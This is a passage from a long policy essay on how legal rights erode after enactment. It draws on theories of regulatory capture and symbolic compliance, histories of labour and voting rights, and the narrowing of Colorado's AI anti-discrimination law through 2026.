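Judges first mentioned these procedures in their opinions, then treated them as evidence, and in some cases eventually accepted their mere existence as proof that the employer had not discriminated. Two Supreme Court decisions on sexual harassment encouraged this. In *Meritor* (1986), the court said that having a grievance procedure did not by itself protect the employer, but suggested that a better one might have. In *Faragher* (1998), it gave employers a defence if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available to her.

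In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and several colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They report that judges deferred to company procedures more often over time. Better procedures could explain that increase, but they less easily explain why judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs lacked clout.

Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and vendors, and finds the same process in privacy law. European law requires "privacy by design" but doesn't make clear what that means in practice, and American regulators demand "adequate" notice without defining adequacy. Companies respond with audits, training and impact assessments, and regulators have started to count these as compliance. Waldman considers the process incomplete and still reversible. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), which examines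 ethics work inside AI companies, concludes that AI policy is subject to the same process.

Colorado's right to human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" is vague enough to start the same sequence. A company could draft a review policy, hire one reviewer and later cite both as proof that it complied. The state's new rules make it harder to refuse a review, but they can't ensure that companies conduct reviews seriously.

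Procedures sometimes help. A complaints office with real authority can fix in a week a problem that a court would take two years to reach, and a policy against discrimination may be the first step towards ending it. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's book, argues that handing the law to managers is not always harmful. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective, a question Edelman's theory leaves open.

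Edelman's theory explains why judges accept paperwork. Burnat and Davidson built a mathematical model of why a developer's customers often look no harder, even though a faulty product can hurt them. In the model, the developer first decides how open to inspection its system will be and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can penalise the developer only if somebody produces evidence. Customers insist on a minimum of openness, such as a set of documents. The developer supplies exactly that minimum, because anything more costs money and helps the regulator.

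Up to the point where no harm is left, the developer's effort is

effort = (*F*/*k*) × (*H* + *A*)

where *F* is the size of the penalty, *k* is the cost of effort, *H* is the developer's exposure through its documents and its customer's monitoring, and *A* is its exposure through independent audits. A customer that has built its work around a product can't easily leave, so it gains little from evidence of a fault and monitors less. That lowers *H*, and the developer's effort falls with it.

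In the model's numerical example, *F* and *k* both equal 1, and harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the developer makes no effort. When switching is hard and there are no independent audits, *H* is 0.23 and the chance of harm is 37%. Making switching easier raises *H* to 0.33 and cuts the chance of harm to 27%. Also adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. The developer's documents are equally complete in all three cases, so an inspector who read only the documents could not tell the cases apart.

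The documents alone give an *H* of 0.18, so audits with an *A* of 0.42 would be enough to eliminate the harm even if customers could never leave. Independent audits are therefore the most powerful remedy in the model. But the numbers are illustrative, the model leaves out reputation and competition, and Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can also become symbolic.

### Concentrated and scattered interests

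In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their essay on the article that Stigler never uses the phrase there. He relied partly on the economist Mancur Olson, who had shown why small groups organise more easily than large ones (ProMarket, University of Chicago, 2021).

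Suppose a rule costs ten developers $6 million each a year and is worth $20 a year to each of five million job applicants. The applicants gain $100 million and the developers lose $60 million, so the rule is worth keeping. But each developer would spend $1 million to get rid of it. Few applicants would give up an afternoon to save $20, especially since they would keep the benefit if other people did the work, so legislators hear mostly from the developers.

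Stigler's rule is too sweeping. An essay in ProMarket for the fiftieth anniversary of his article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and the near-unanimous vote for Minnesota's nudification ban doesn't look like support for a law that industry obtained for its own benefit. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's defence of a less absolute version. Even rules that make people safer can favour large companies. Drug approval, for instance, is so expensive that established firms cope with it far better than small innovators. By the same logic, a large AI developer might welcome an audit requirement that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet. Rights-holders could still benefit from the audits, so an industry's support for a rule doesn't prove that the rule is weak.

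Companies can also influence rules through the technology they build. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use privacy and safety tools to avoid existing rules and to shape new ones. Yew and Judge take the distinction between avoiding and shaping rules from the law professor Tim Wu, who applied it to file-sharing software and copyright.

Their examples of avoidance include a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard matched encrypted data to find out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Google said that neither side could see the other's personally identifiable information. Privacy laws generally apply only to personal data, so if encrypted data falls outside that category, the shopper can't use those laws to refuse. In effect, the companies have deliberately produced drift, because her privacy rights remain in law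 but don't apply to this use of her data.

AI companies have also tried to shape new rules. Google told the European Union in 2021 that privacy-protecting methods would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's requirements for datasets. It also asked for open-source software to be left out of the Act. The final text exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both described the science of testing AI for dangers as "nascent", and Anthropic gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" in California. Yew and Judge see this reasoning as circular and convenient for companies, which present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support binding law, and then fund more research into them.

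This fits with earlier research. In 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to steer governments away from strict rules. In 2021, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared the industry's lobbying with that of tobacco companies.

Yew and Judge don't argue that the tools are useless, and encryption does protect people's messages. Their evidence is stronger on what companies asked for than on why legislators agreed. Small developers and academics also wanted an open-source exemption, and the science of testing may have been immature. If a company calls for delay because the science is immature, a useful check is whether it accepts binding rules once the science matures.

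### Law as a place to fight

Galanter, Edelman and Stigler each explain how the stronger side extends its advantage. Other scholars take the contest view furthest, treating the struggle between the sides as the normal condition of law.

They begin by arguing that a written right depends on people to apply it. Stuart Scheingold's *The Politics of Rights* (1974) calls the opposite belief the "myth of rights", in which a lawsuit leads to a judge's declaration, the declaration leads to compliance, and compliance leads to social change. Each step can fail. A court could declare that the accountant in Denver has a right to her letter, and employers could still ignore the ruling. Even if they obeyed it, the letters might not change whom they hired.

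The next premise is that people with opposing interests will fight over each of these steps, and that the better organised side will usually win more often. If nothing else mattered, a written right would reflect only which side was stronger at the time of the vote, and it would lose its force as soon as the balance of power shifted.

The historian E. P. Thompson rejected that conclusion in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), a study of England's Black Act of 1723, which created dozens of new capital offences. Thompson accepted that the Act protected the property of the rich. But he argued that law helps the powerful justify their position only if people think it is fair, and people won't think so for long if it never goes against the powerful. The law therefore has to constrain them sometimes, and poor people could occasionally use it to win. Thompson called the rule of law "an unqualified human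 good", which dismayed fellow Marxists who saw law purely as an instrument of class power.

Thompson's argument, however, depends on people being able to see violations. A court would soon lose credibility if lords won every public trial, but a hiring tool can wrongly reject thousands of people without discrediting anyone if those people never hear of it. This is another reason why notice matters, even if a letter arrives too late to help the person who receives it.

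The last premise is that a right can help its holders organise. Scheingold argued that rights work better as political resources than as guarantees, and Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) supported this with evidence from the American campaign for equal pay between jobs of comparable worth. The courts largely turned against the campaign in the 1980s. In the best-known case, a union won a large judgment against Washington State in 1983, but an appeals court overturned it two years later. The state still agreed to a settlement that raised many women's pay. McCann found that lawsuits had helped activists recruit members, attract publicity and pressure employers, and that many women came to see low pay as an injustice they could challenge.

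If these premises are true, a written right is worth having even though its holders must keep defending it, because the weaker side can organise around it and the stronger side has to justify not honouring it.

How far McCann's finding extends to AI depends on who holds the rights. The women in his study worked together, many belonged to unions, and the unions survived losing in court. Rejected job applicants don't know one another, and most will eventually find a job and lose interest.

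### Telling erosion from repair

The contest view can make law sound more fragile than it is. People usually keep to contracts, pay their taxes and stop at red lights without disputing what the rules mean, and scholars who study lawsuits see the exceptions. Even in litigation, Galanter notes, the parties disagree about the rules in only a small fraction of cases. Large technology companies also make expensive changes to comply with the law. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) describes how Meta added consent procedures and reorganised its handling of European users' data because it earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and non-compliance is costly. Still, Meta had also received more than €2.5 billion in fines under the same law, so its compliance was incomplete and contested. A lack of disputes can also mean that people have given up.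 Galanter suggests that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents resign themselves to losing.

Not every change to a right is an attack on it. Legislators make mistakes, especially about technology that changes every few months, and in a democracy the losing side is entitled to try again. A theory that counted every amendment as erosion would include corrections to badly drafted laws. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises this problem for the European Union's AI Act. It rates the Act's oversight system as adequate at correcting faults, but the EU's deferral of key duties makes it less clear whether the system can correct itself.

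The most direct way to tell erosion from repair is to compare what rights-holders get before and after the change. The length of the law is a poor guide. Suppose a law makes employers send applicants a letter every time they use hiring software. Employers send 100,000 letters a year, most people throw them away, and 200 applicants get an error corrected. The legislature then limits the duty to rejected applicants but requires each letter to include the main reasons. Employers now send 20,000 letters a year, and 900 applicants get an error corrected. This change repairs the right, even though it narrows the duty, because more people get errors corrected. If the legislature had instead exempted the most widely used ranking tools and corrections had fallen to 40, the right would have eroded, even if the new law were twice as long.

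Erosion in this sense isn't always wrong. A legislature might decide to accept 160 fewer corrections to relieve small businesses of a heavy burden. But it would then be weakening the right for somebody else's benefit, and people should be able to debate that openly without calling it a technical fix.

Often nobody has counted the corrections, or the change is too recent to have had any effect, so the best available evidence is how well the change fits the reason given for it. A company's complaint that one definition is unclear justifies clarifying that definition, but not exempting the whole industry. It also helps to know whether rights-holders or their proxies supported the change, and whether the old protection stayed in force until the new one was ready.

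Delays are easier to judge than most changes, because the reason for a delay should eventually expire. If a regulator postpones a duty for a year because the technical standards aren't finished, the duty should begin once they are. If the regulator postpones it again for a new reason after the standards are published, the delay is much more likely to be erosion.

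## The record of older rights: statistics and histories

Constitutional rights have a longer record than any AI law. Almost every country has a written constitution, countries have added rights at different times, and outside monitors have reported for decades on how governments behave. Researchers can therefore check whether governments behaved better after adding a right to their constitutions.

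### Rights that come with an organisation

The law professors Chilton and Versteeg tested six political rights in 186 countries in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016). Their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) covers eight rights in 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. Three are associated with better government practice: the right to unionise, the right to form political parties, and freedom of religion. The other five (free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture, and the rights to education and health care) make no measurable difference.

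Simple comparisons could mislead because a country that is becoming freer may put a right to unionise in its new constitution and also stop arresting organisers, without the first change causing the second. For the article, Chilton and Versteeg used each country's history of adopting rights to estimate how inclined it was to adopt them, according to their working paper. They then compared countries that had a particular right with countries that were about equally likely to have it but did not. For the book, they compared each country that adopted a right with countries that made no such change over the same 11 years. If international pressure was improving governments everywhere, both groups would improve, and only the adopting country's extra improvement would count as evidence that the right had an effect.

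In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg explain the pattern by asking who can penalize a government for violating a right. Citizens first have to agree that the government has crossed a line, which is the coordination problem that Weingast's model describes. Then enough of them have to act, although each would be safer staying at home. A union can help with both. It can tell its members that a new law breaches the constitution, and a member who expects thousands of colleagues at a protest is more likely to go. Unions, churches and parties also exist for other reasons, so they don't have to recruit people who care about constitutional rights. A free-speech group has to recruit such people, even though they can speak freely without joining.

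Two survey experiments suggest that most people won't defend an individual right just because it is written down. Chilton and Versteeg told some Turkish respondents that a ban on Wikipedia violated their constitution, and told some Americans that torturing terrorism suspects violated the Bill of Rights. Support for the ban and for torture barely changed.

Their case studies suggest that organisations also need time to grow. In Poland, protest groups that formed after the government began suppressing dissent couldn't stop it. In Russia, the Orthodox Church was so powerful that for many years it didn't have to assert its rights. It is hard to separate the effect of the right from that of the organisation here, since a church that strong might have done as well without a constitutional clause.

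Even well-organised groups eventually lose to a government that is determined enough. Chilton and Versteeg therefore compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a government down but can't always stop it. The delay may still be valuable because, as Linos points out in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a temporary change of focus sometimes derails a project for good.

Linos admires the book's method but doubts its theory. People care far more about the content of a right than about which side of the road they drive on, so Linos finds "coordination" an awkward name for what rights do. Linos also considers the theory static, because it leaves out the possibility that leaders begin by paying lip service to rights and the next generation, having grown up with the language, believes in them. Constitutions are also often vague, and Linos asks whether a rule such as "always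 drive on the side of the road which maximizes safety" would help anyone prove she was in the right.

That last doubt applies less to statutes with firm deadlines, such as Colorado's, so a well-drafted individual right may do more than the weak results for free speech suggest.

Linos also saw the Covid-19 pandemic as a hard test of the theory, since governments everywhere had an excuse to restrict rights. They seemed to restrict freedom of religion and the right to unionise somewhat less than freedom of movement and the right to education. But governments had medical reasons to limit movement and close schools, and Linos was writing too early to know which restrictions would last.

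Dyevre (2023), in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, considers the book the strongest evidence so far on whether constitutional rights work, but warns against treating its findings as settled before other researchers replicate them. The data are observational, and countries may differ in unmeasured ways. The book also leaves out several rights, including equal treatment and a fair trial. Those two are probably the constitutional rights most similar to the rights in AI laws, which mostly concern discrimination, notice and the chance to contest a decision.

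The accountant in Denver would exercise her right alone, so Chilton and Versteeg's theory predicts that it will be weak unless an organisation takes up her cause. But their statistics measure what governments do, and companies, unlike governments, are subject to a state that can punish them. The finding that organisations help protect rights seems more likely to apply to companies than the finding that individual rights have no effect.

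### Why some reforms unravelled

Constitutions are unusually hard to change. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Patashnik examined what happened to ordinary American laws after they passed, comparing reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, pollution permits, welfare and government purchasing. Some were undone within a few years. Those that lasted had broken up the old arrangement of agencies, committees and lobbyists and given new groups a reason to defend the change.

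Airline deregulation lasted. Before 1978, American airlines needed the Civil Aeronautics Board's approval to change their fares, routes or ownership, according to the Transportation Research Board. This protected established airlines from competition. Congress ended the controls and set a date for closing the board, so an airline that later wanted protection from a cheaper rival had no regulator to ask. Button, in *Really Opening Up the American Skies*, describes how low-cost carriers such as Southwest then took a growing share of the market. Those carriers would have had much to lose from a return to the old system, and so would passengers, whose numbers rose from about 275 million in 1978 to 600 million in 1997, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Sky High*. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, found the transition long and sometimes unpredictable, but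 saw little reason to second-guess deregulation.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did worse. It lowered tax rates and paid for this by removing many special tax breaks. Mehrotra and Bayer (2019), in *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform*, trace what happened next:

| | Before the reform | 1988 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top rate of individual income tax | 50% | 28% | 39.6% (1993) |
| Cost of tax breaks, as a share of GDP | 8.7% | 6% | 7.5% (2002) |

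On both measures, slightly more than half of the reform's effect had disappeared. The economist Milton Friedman had predicted this kind of erosion before the Act passed, writing that lobbyists would get back to work and that members of Congress would need campaign funds. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, attribute it to the reform having left the same congressional committees able to grant tax breaks under the same rules, while companies still had good reason to ask for them.

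Large budget deficits are a competing explanation, and Mehrotra and Bayer give them considerable weight. Deficits put pressure on Congress to raise rates, but they can't explain why Congress also brought back tax breaks, which made the deficits worse. Patashnik's explanation fits the return of the tax breaks better.

Laws are also vulnerable when their costs arrive before their benefits. American workers began paying the Social Security payroll tax in 1937, but the original law scheduled no monthly pensions until 1942. Patashnik and Zelizer write that Congress, worried about the programme's popularity, moved the first payments forward to 1940 and made them more generous. In 1988 Congress voted by a large majority to expand Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, but it repealed the law about a year later, after opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would have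 to pay the maximum $800 charge. This makes an AI law even weaker before its start date, since nobody has yet received a letter or won an appeal under it.

These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, because Patashnik chose well-known reforms whose fate he already knew. Patashnik and Zelizer say their article aims at synthesis, not rigorous testing. Airline deregulation also removed rules on companies, whereas rights against AI developers would add them. If developers would profit from removing those rights, the rights may need more support to survive than deregulation did, since companies could profit from entering the deregulated market.

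Broader counts suggest that laws last longer than the famous failures imply. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research in which a federal spending programme had about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, about nine in ten would last the decade. The risk was higher when the party make-up of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created the programme. But a programme can lose half its budget and still count as surviving, and most spending programmes have recipients who notice when the money stops. Long histories of single rights show more of what happens to a right while it remains law.

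### Dismissals during union drives

Since 1935, the National Labor Relations Act has forbidden American employers to fire workers for supporting a union. Congress has since narrowed the Act, for example by excluding independent contractors in 1947, but it has never removed the ban. Chilton and Versteeg's results suggest that a right like this should hold up well, because unions have the means and the motive to defend it.

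However, workers need the ban most before they have a union. If an employer fires the three people organising a warehouse, the union that would have protected them may never form.

In *Promises to Keep* (1983), the law professor Paul Weiler tried to measure how often employers illegally fired union supporters. In 1980, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the National Labor Relations Act, secured offers of reinstatement for about 10,000 workers, and about 200,000 workers voted for a union. Weiler concluded that a union supporter had about a one in twenty chance of being fired illegally.

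Robert LaLonde and Bernard Meltzer objected in 1991 that this figure was too high, because many of the 10,000 workers had lost their jobs in disputes unrelated to a union election. John Schmitt and Ben Zipperer tried to account for those cases in *Dropping the Ax* (2009) and still estimated that employers had illegally fired workers in more than a quarter of election campaigns since 2000, up from about 16% in the late 1990s.

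Other methods give results in the same range. Kate Bronfenbrenner's *No Holds Barred* (2009), which used official documents and a survey of union organisers, put the share of campaigns with dismissals at 34% for 1999 to 2003. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unlawful* (2019) found that workers or unions had filed charges of illegal firing in about a fifth of elections in 2016 and 2017. Charges can be false, organisers may exaggerate, and some fired workers never complain, so none of these figures is exact. Most of the researchers also sympathise with unions. But even LaLonde and Meltzer disputed only the size of the problem. The same figures show that most employers got through a campaign without an illegal dismissal.

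The remedy helps explain why so many other employers broke the rule. An employer that breaks it must offer the worker her job back and pay her lost wages, minus whatever she earned elsewhere. The Board cannot fine the employer, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that the Board may compensate workers but not punish employers. By Weiler's account, the average award in 1980 was about $2,000, or very roughly $8,000 in today's money. Weiler also reported research finding that only about 40% of the workers entitled to return did so, and that most of those left within a year or two.

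Suppose an employer with 200 staff expects a union to add $400,000 a year to its wage bill. It fires the main organiser, who earns $900 a week and finds a similar job ten weeks later. If the Board proves the case, the employer owes her $9,000 plus interest, however many years the case takes. Even an employer certain of being caught would save far more than it paid if the dismissal frightened her colleagues into dropping the union.

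The organiser can't sue under the Act herself. She has to persuade the Board's general counsel to bring a case, and courts generally can't review a refusal. For most of 2025, the Board also had too few members to decide cases, after President Trump dismissed one of them. Undocumented immigrants, who are often the easiest to intimidate, have even less protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the Board can't award them back pay.

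Unions have tried repeatedly to strengthen the remedy. A bill that would have increased back pay passed the House of Representatives in 1977 but was blocked by a Senate filibuster the next year, and later bills failed too. In 2022, the Board added compensation for other financial losses, such as medical bills after a worker loses her insurance, but federal appeals courts soon disagreed about whether it had that power.

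Unions were the most obvious force for reform, and they have shrunk. They represented about a third of private-sector workers in the mid-1950s, and only about 6% belong to one today. Illegal dismissals contributed to the decline, but many jobs also moved out of heavily unionised industries. This shows that an organisation that protects a right can weaken for reasons outside the law, and the right may then weaken too.

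An AI statute with a modest penalty and a single public enforcer could follow the same course even if no one repealed any of it. The comparison has limits, because an employer can end many union drives for good by delaying them a few months, while a developer usually gains much less from withholding a single notice.

### Voting rights: permission in advance

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but Southern states evaded it for most of the following century through poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices. In 1965, fewer than 7% of eligible Black residents of Mississippi were registered to vote. Two years after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, about 60% were.

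Part of the Voting Rights Act's strength came from preclearance. States and counties with a record of discrimination needed approval from the Justice Department or a federal court before they could change any voting rule, even the location of a polling station. They had to show in advance that a change was not discriminatory, so voters didn't have to spend years in court challenging a rule that was already affecting elections.

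Desmond Ang measured the effect of preclearance in *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (2019) by comparing turnout in places that Congress made subject to it in 1975 with turnout in similar places that were not. Preclearance raised turnout by 4 to 8 percentage points in the long run, mainly because more minority citizens voted.

In 2006, Congress renewed preclearance for 25 years by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 390 to 33 in the House. Seven years later, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places preclearance covered. The formula relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s, and Chief Justice Roberts noted that the Justice Department had objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade but only 0.16% in the decade before the renewal. The majority thought the problem had largely gone away. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent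 that preclearance had caused the improvement, and that the department had still blocked more than 700 changes between 1982 and 2006.

A low rate of objections fits both accounts, since states might have stopped wanting to discriminate or stopped proposing changes they knew the department would reject. Texas provided some evidence for Ginsburg's account. On the day of the ruling, it announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had refused to approve in 2012. Voters challenged the law under another part of the Act, but a federal appeals court did not confirm its discriminatory effect until 2016.

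The preclearance requirement is still law, but without a formula it applies almost nowhere. Congress could write a new formula but has not.

Researchers disagree about what the ruling did to turnout. In *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout* (2024), Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange of the Brennan Center, which supports preclearance, found that the gap between white and Black turnout had grown almost twice as fast in formerly covered areas as in comparable places. They estimated that the gap was about 5 percentage points wider in 2022 than it would have been with preclearance. In an earlier paper, *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White found no significant fall in Black registration or turnout. The results may differ because new restrictions took several years to add up, or because campaigners at first offset them by working harder to bring out voters. Turnout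 also doesn't measure all of the harm, because people can vote in districts whose boundaries make their votes count for little.

### Voting rights: the same words, read again

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act applies nationwide and allows challenges to discriminatory rules after they take effect. In 1980, four Supreme Court justices read it as covering only deliberate discrimination, which is hard to prove. Civil rights groups protested, and two years later Congress amended the section so that discriminatory results could be enough to prove a violation. For the next four decades, Section 2 was the main tool for challenging electoral maps that split up minority communities or packed them together.

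Congress has not changed that wording since, but in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Supreme Court changed what voters must prove. It held 6–3 that a map violates Section 2 only if the evidence supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Challengers must now produce an alternative map, drawn without using race, that serves all the state's lawful aims just as well. Those aims can include helping the governing party.

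The majority argued that the Constitution limits what Congress can demand, and that much had changed since the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) summarises the majority's view that Black voters now take part in elections at rates similar to or higher than those of other voters, and that race and party have become so closely linked that a partisan complaint can be presented as a racial one. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that, because of this link, a state can break up Black voters' districts and say that it was only trying to beat the party most of them support.

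Within weeks of the Supreme Court's ruling on the Voting Rights Act, some states had begun eliminating majority-minority districts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Leave Little of Voting Rights Act Left After New Ruling*, it was the third time in 13 years that the Court had narrowed a key provision of the Act.

Another dispute concerns who may sue under Section 2. Voters and advocacy groups have brought most of these cases, according to *Supreme Court sends Native American voting rights decision back to lower court* (Whitehurst, 2026). But the federal appeals court for seven Midwestern and Southern states ruled in 2023 that only the US attorney general can enforce the section, as the National Constitution Center's *The next major challenge to the Voting Rights Act* explains. That reading would leave voters in those states dependent on a presidential appointee.

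In May 2026, the Supreme Court could have settled the question in a case that two Native American tribes had brought against North Dakota, but it sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Callais*. Justice Jackson objected in the Court's order in *No. 25-253* (2026) that *Callais* had not dealt with private lawsuits. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in June the Court left in place a ruling that bars private suits in the same seven states over another right in the Act, which lets voters who are disabled or can't read choose someone to help them. According to the Native American Rights Fund, the tribes asked in August to add a claim that North Dakota had violated the Constitution by discriminating intentionally.

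The Voting Rights Act had most of the supports that theorists recommend: large majorities in Congress, a specialised enforcer, private lawsuits and organised defenders with decades of experience. Those defenders won in Congress in 1982 and 2006 but lost in the Supreme Court, whose justices voters can't remove. A developer that can't get an AI law repealed may likewise do better in court, especially if it can argue that the law is unconstitutional.

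The Act also regulated conduct that changed slowly, an advantage AI laws lack. States usually redraw their districts once a decade, so a ruling that takes four years can still affect several elections. A developer may replace a hiring tool many times in four years, so employers might no longer be using a version by the time a court ruled on it.

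## What happened to AI laws after they were passed

Colorado and the European Union passed the two best-known AI laws. In both places, legislators postponed and narrowed their own law before anyone had enforced its main duties. By comparison, the Voting Rights Act was 48 years old when the Supreme Court disabled its preclearance requirement.

### Colorado's first AI law

The Act that gives the Denver accountant her letter replaced one that offered her more protection. Governor Jared Polis signed the original, Senate Bill 24-205, on 17 May 2024. According to Plural Policy's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered systems that put people at a disadvantage because of a characteristic such as race, sex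 or disability, even if nobody intended it. If a developer had met the Act's documentation requirements, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

Employers and other deployers had a duty of care too. HR Dive reported that they needed a risk-management programme and had to assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of any modification.

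These duties would have protected the accountant before she applied. If a ranking tool marked people down for career breaks, and so rejected more mothers than fathers, the employer could have noticed during the yearly assessment, without the accountant having to ask for anything.

Polis had doubts about the law from the start. In a letter, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, according to National Law Review. That gave them more than 20 months to amend the law, during which companies could lobby them.

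Colorado legislators tried to amend the state's AI law in a special session in August 2025 but gave up, as KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reported. They could agree only on a delay, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued, among other things, that the law would make developers rework their models' outputs to fit views the state preferred, which would violate the First Amendment (National Law Review (2026) lists its other constitutional claims). Two weeks later the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law required companies to prevent even unintended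 differences in results between races or sexes, yet exempted systems designed to increase diversity.

No judge has ruled on these arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked to suspend the case. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. The order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado prevents Weiser even from opening an investigation. It also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session, although the legislature had not yet enacted one. Violations during the halt stay exempt after it ends, even under a later attorney general.

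The judge found that the halt would not harm anyone outside the case. Job applicants were outside the case, and the official who serves as their proxy had agreed to the halt.

Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. xAI's lawsuit probably sped up the change, but the law might well have been narrowed without it. Polis had been asking for changes for two years, and legislators had already tried to make them.

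### What Colorado kept and what it dropped

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, and after modifications | None |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes, though a prominent posting is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
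| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The duties the legislature dropped all required companies to look for harm without waiting for a complaint. The rights it kept mostly depend on the accountant noticing something and asking. For example, she can correct a wrong graduation date, but she can't use the Act to challenge the score the tool calculated from it. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) also lists detailed consumer disclosures among the provisions dropped, so the explanation she still gets is less detailed than the one she would have received under the original Act.

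She can still sue an employer for discrimination under older laws, and the new Act says that using an automated tool is no defence. But she would first have to suspect discrimination and then find evidence, which an impact assessment might have supplied.

Some people get even less protection because the Act exempts most health-care organisations, except in their own hiring, and treats insurers covered by an existing Colorado law on algorithms as already compliant. The Act's list of sensitive decisions includes eligibility for public benefits. However, Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office considers the Act not to apply to state and local governments, though it encourages them to comply voluntarily. A family that loses food assistance because of a county's software may therefore have no right to an explanation under the Act.

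It is hard to tell whether the replacement weakened the law or improved it. Nobody received a letter or an assessment under the old Act, so there are no results to compare. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored the original law, the delay and the replacement, and two of the original's House supporters also sponsored the replacement. They may have thought the new version was better, or accepted it as the best deal available while a lawsuit was pending and enforcement was frozen. Companies had complained that "reasonable care" was vague and that assessments were expensive. Those complaints would justify a clearer definition or a simpler form, but the legislature removed both the duty of reasonable care and the duty to do assessments.

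Dropping the preventive duties weakened protections only if those duties would otherwise have taken effect, and by May 2026 that was doubtful. A narrow duty that takes effect helps the accountant more than a broad one that legislators postpone every year. The legislature was also still willing to regulate AI. In the same session it passed a Chatbot Safety Act, which the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes. Chatbot operators will have to estimate users' ages, tell people they are talking to a machine, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

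### Getting to 1 January 2027

Colorado's new AI Act starts on 1 January 2027, although some news reports say that the state's AI law took effect in June 2026. The Colorado General Assembly gave the old Act's repeal the same January date as most of the new text, so on a literal reading the old duties began on 30 June and will lapse after six months. But Weiser had confirmed that he wouldn't enforce them over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026), and the court order prevented him from doing so anyway. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls the old law "never implemented", which fairly describes its practical effect.

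The new Act left several hard questions to the attorney general's rules. The main dispute at a hearing on 26 October was whether a tool "materially influences" a decision when a recruiter independently reaches the same result. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that speakers also disagreed about whether to judge a human review by the reviewer's independence or by whether the outcome ever changes. Crenshaw, speaking for the Chamber of Commerce, complained that the state had published no estimate of what the rules would cost businesses.

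Weiser's department adopted the rules on 19 November without the one-year delay the Chamber wanted. National Law Review notes that the rules count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, which may be broader than companies expected. Weiser still had to issue a formal opinion and file the rules with the Secretary of State. The rules become final 20 days after publication, so they need to be published by about 12 December to be final by New Year's Day. The Act's clause on effective dates does not make the start date conditional on the rules being ready, although Davis Polk describes it that way.

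xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, as Moore & Van Allen explain, which gives it until about 17 December. The court order doesn't say what happens to the ban on enforcement if xAI never asks.

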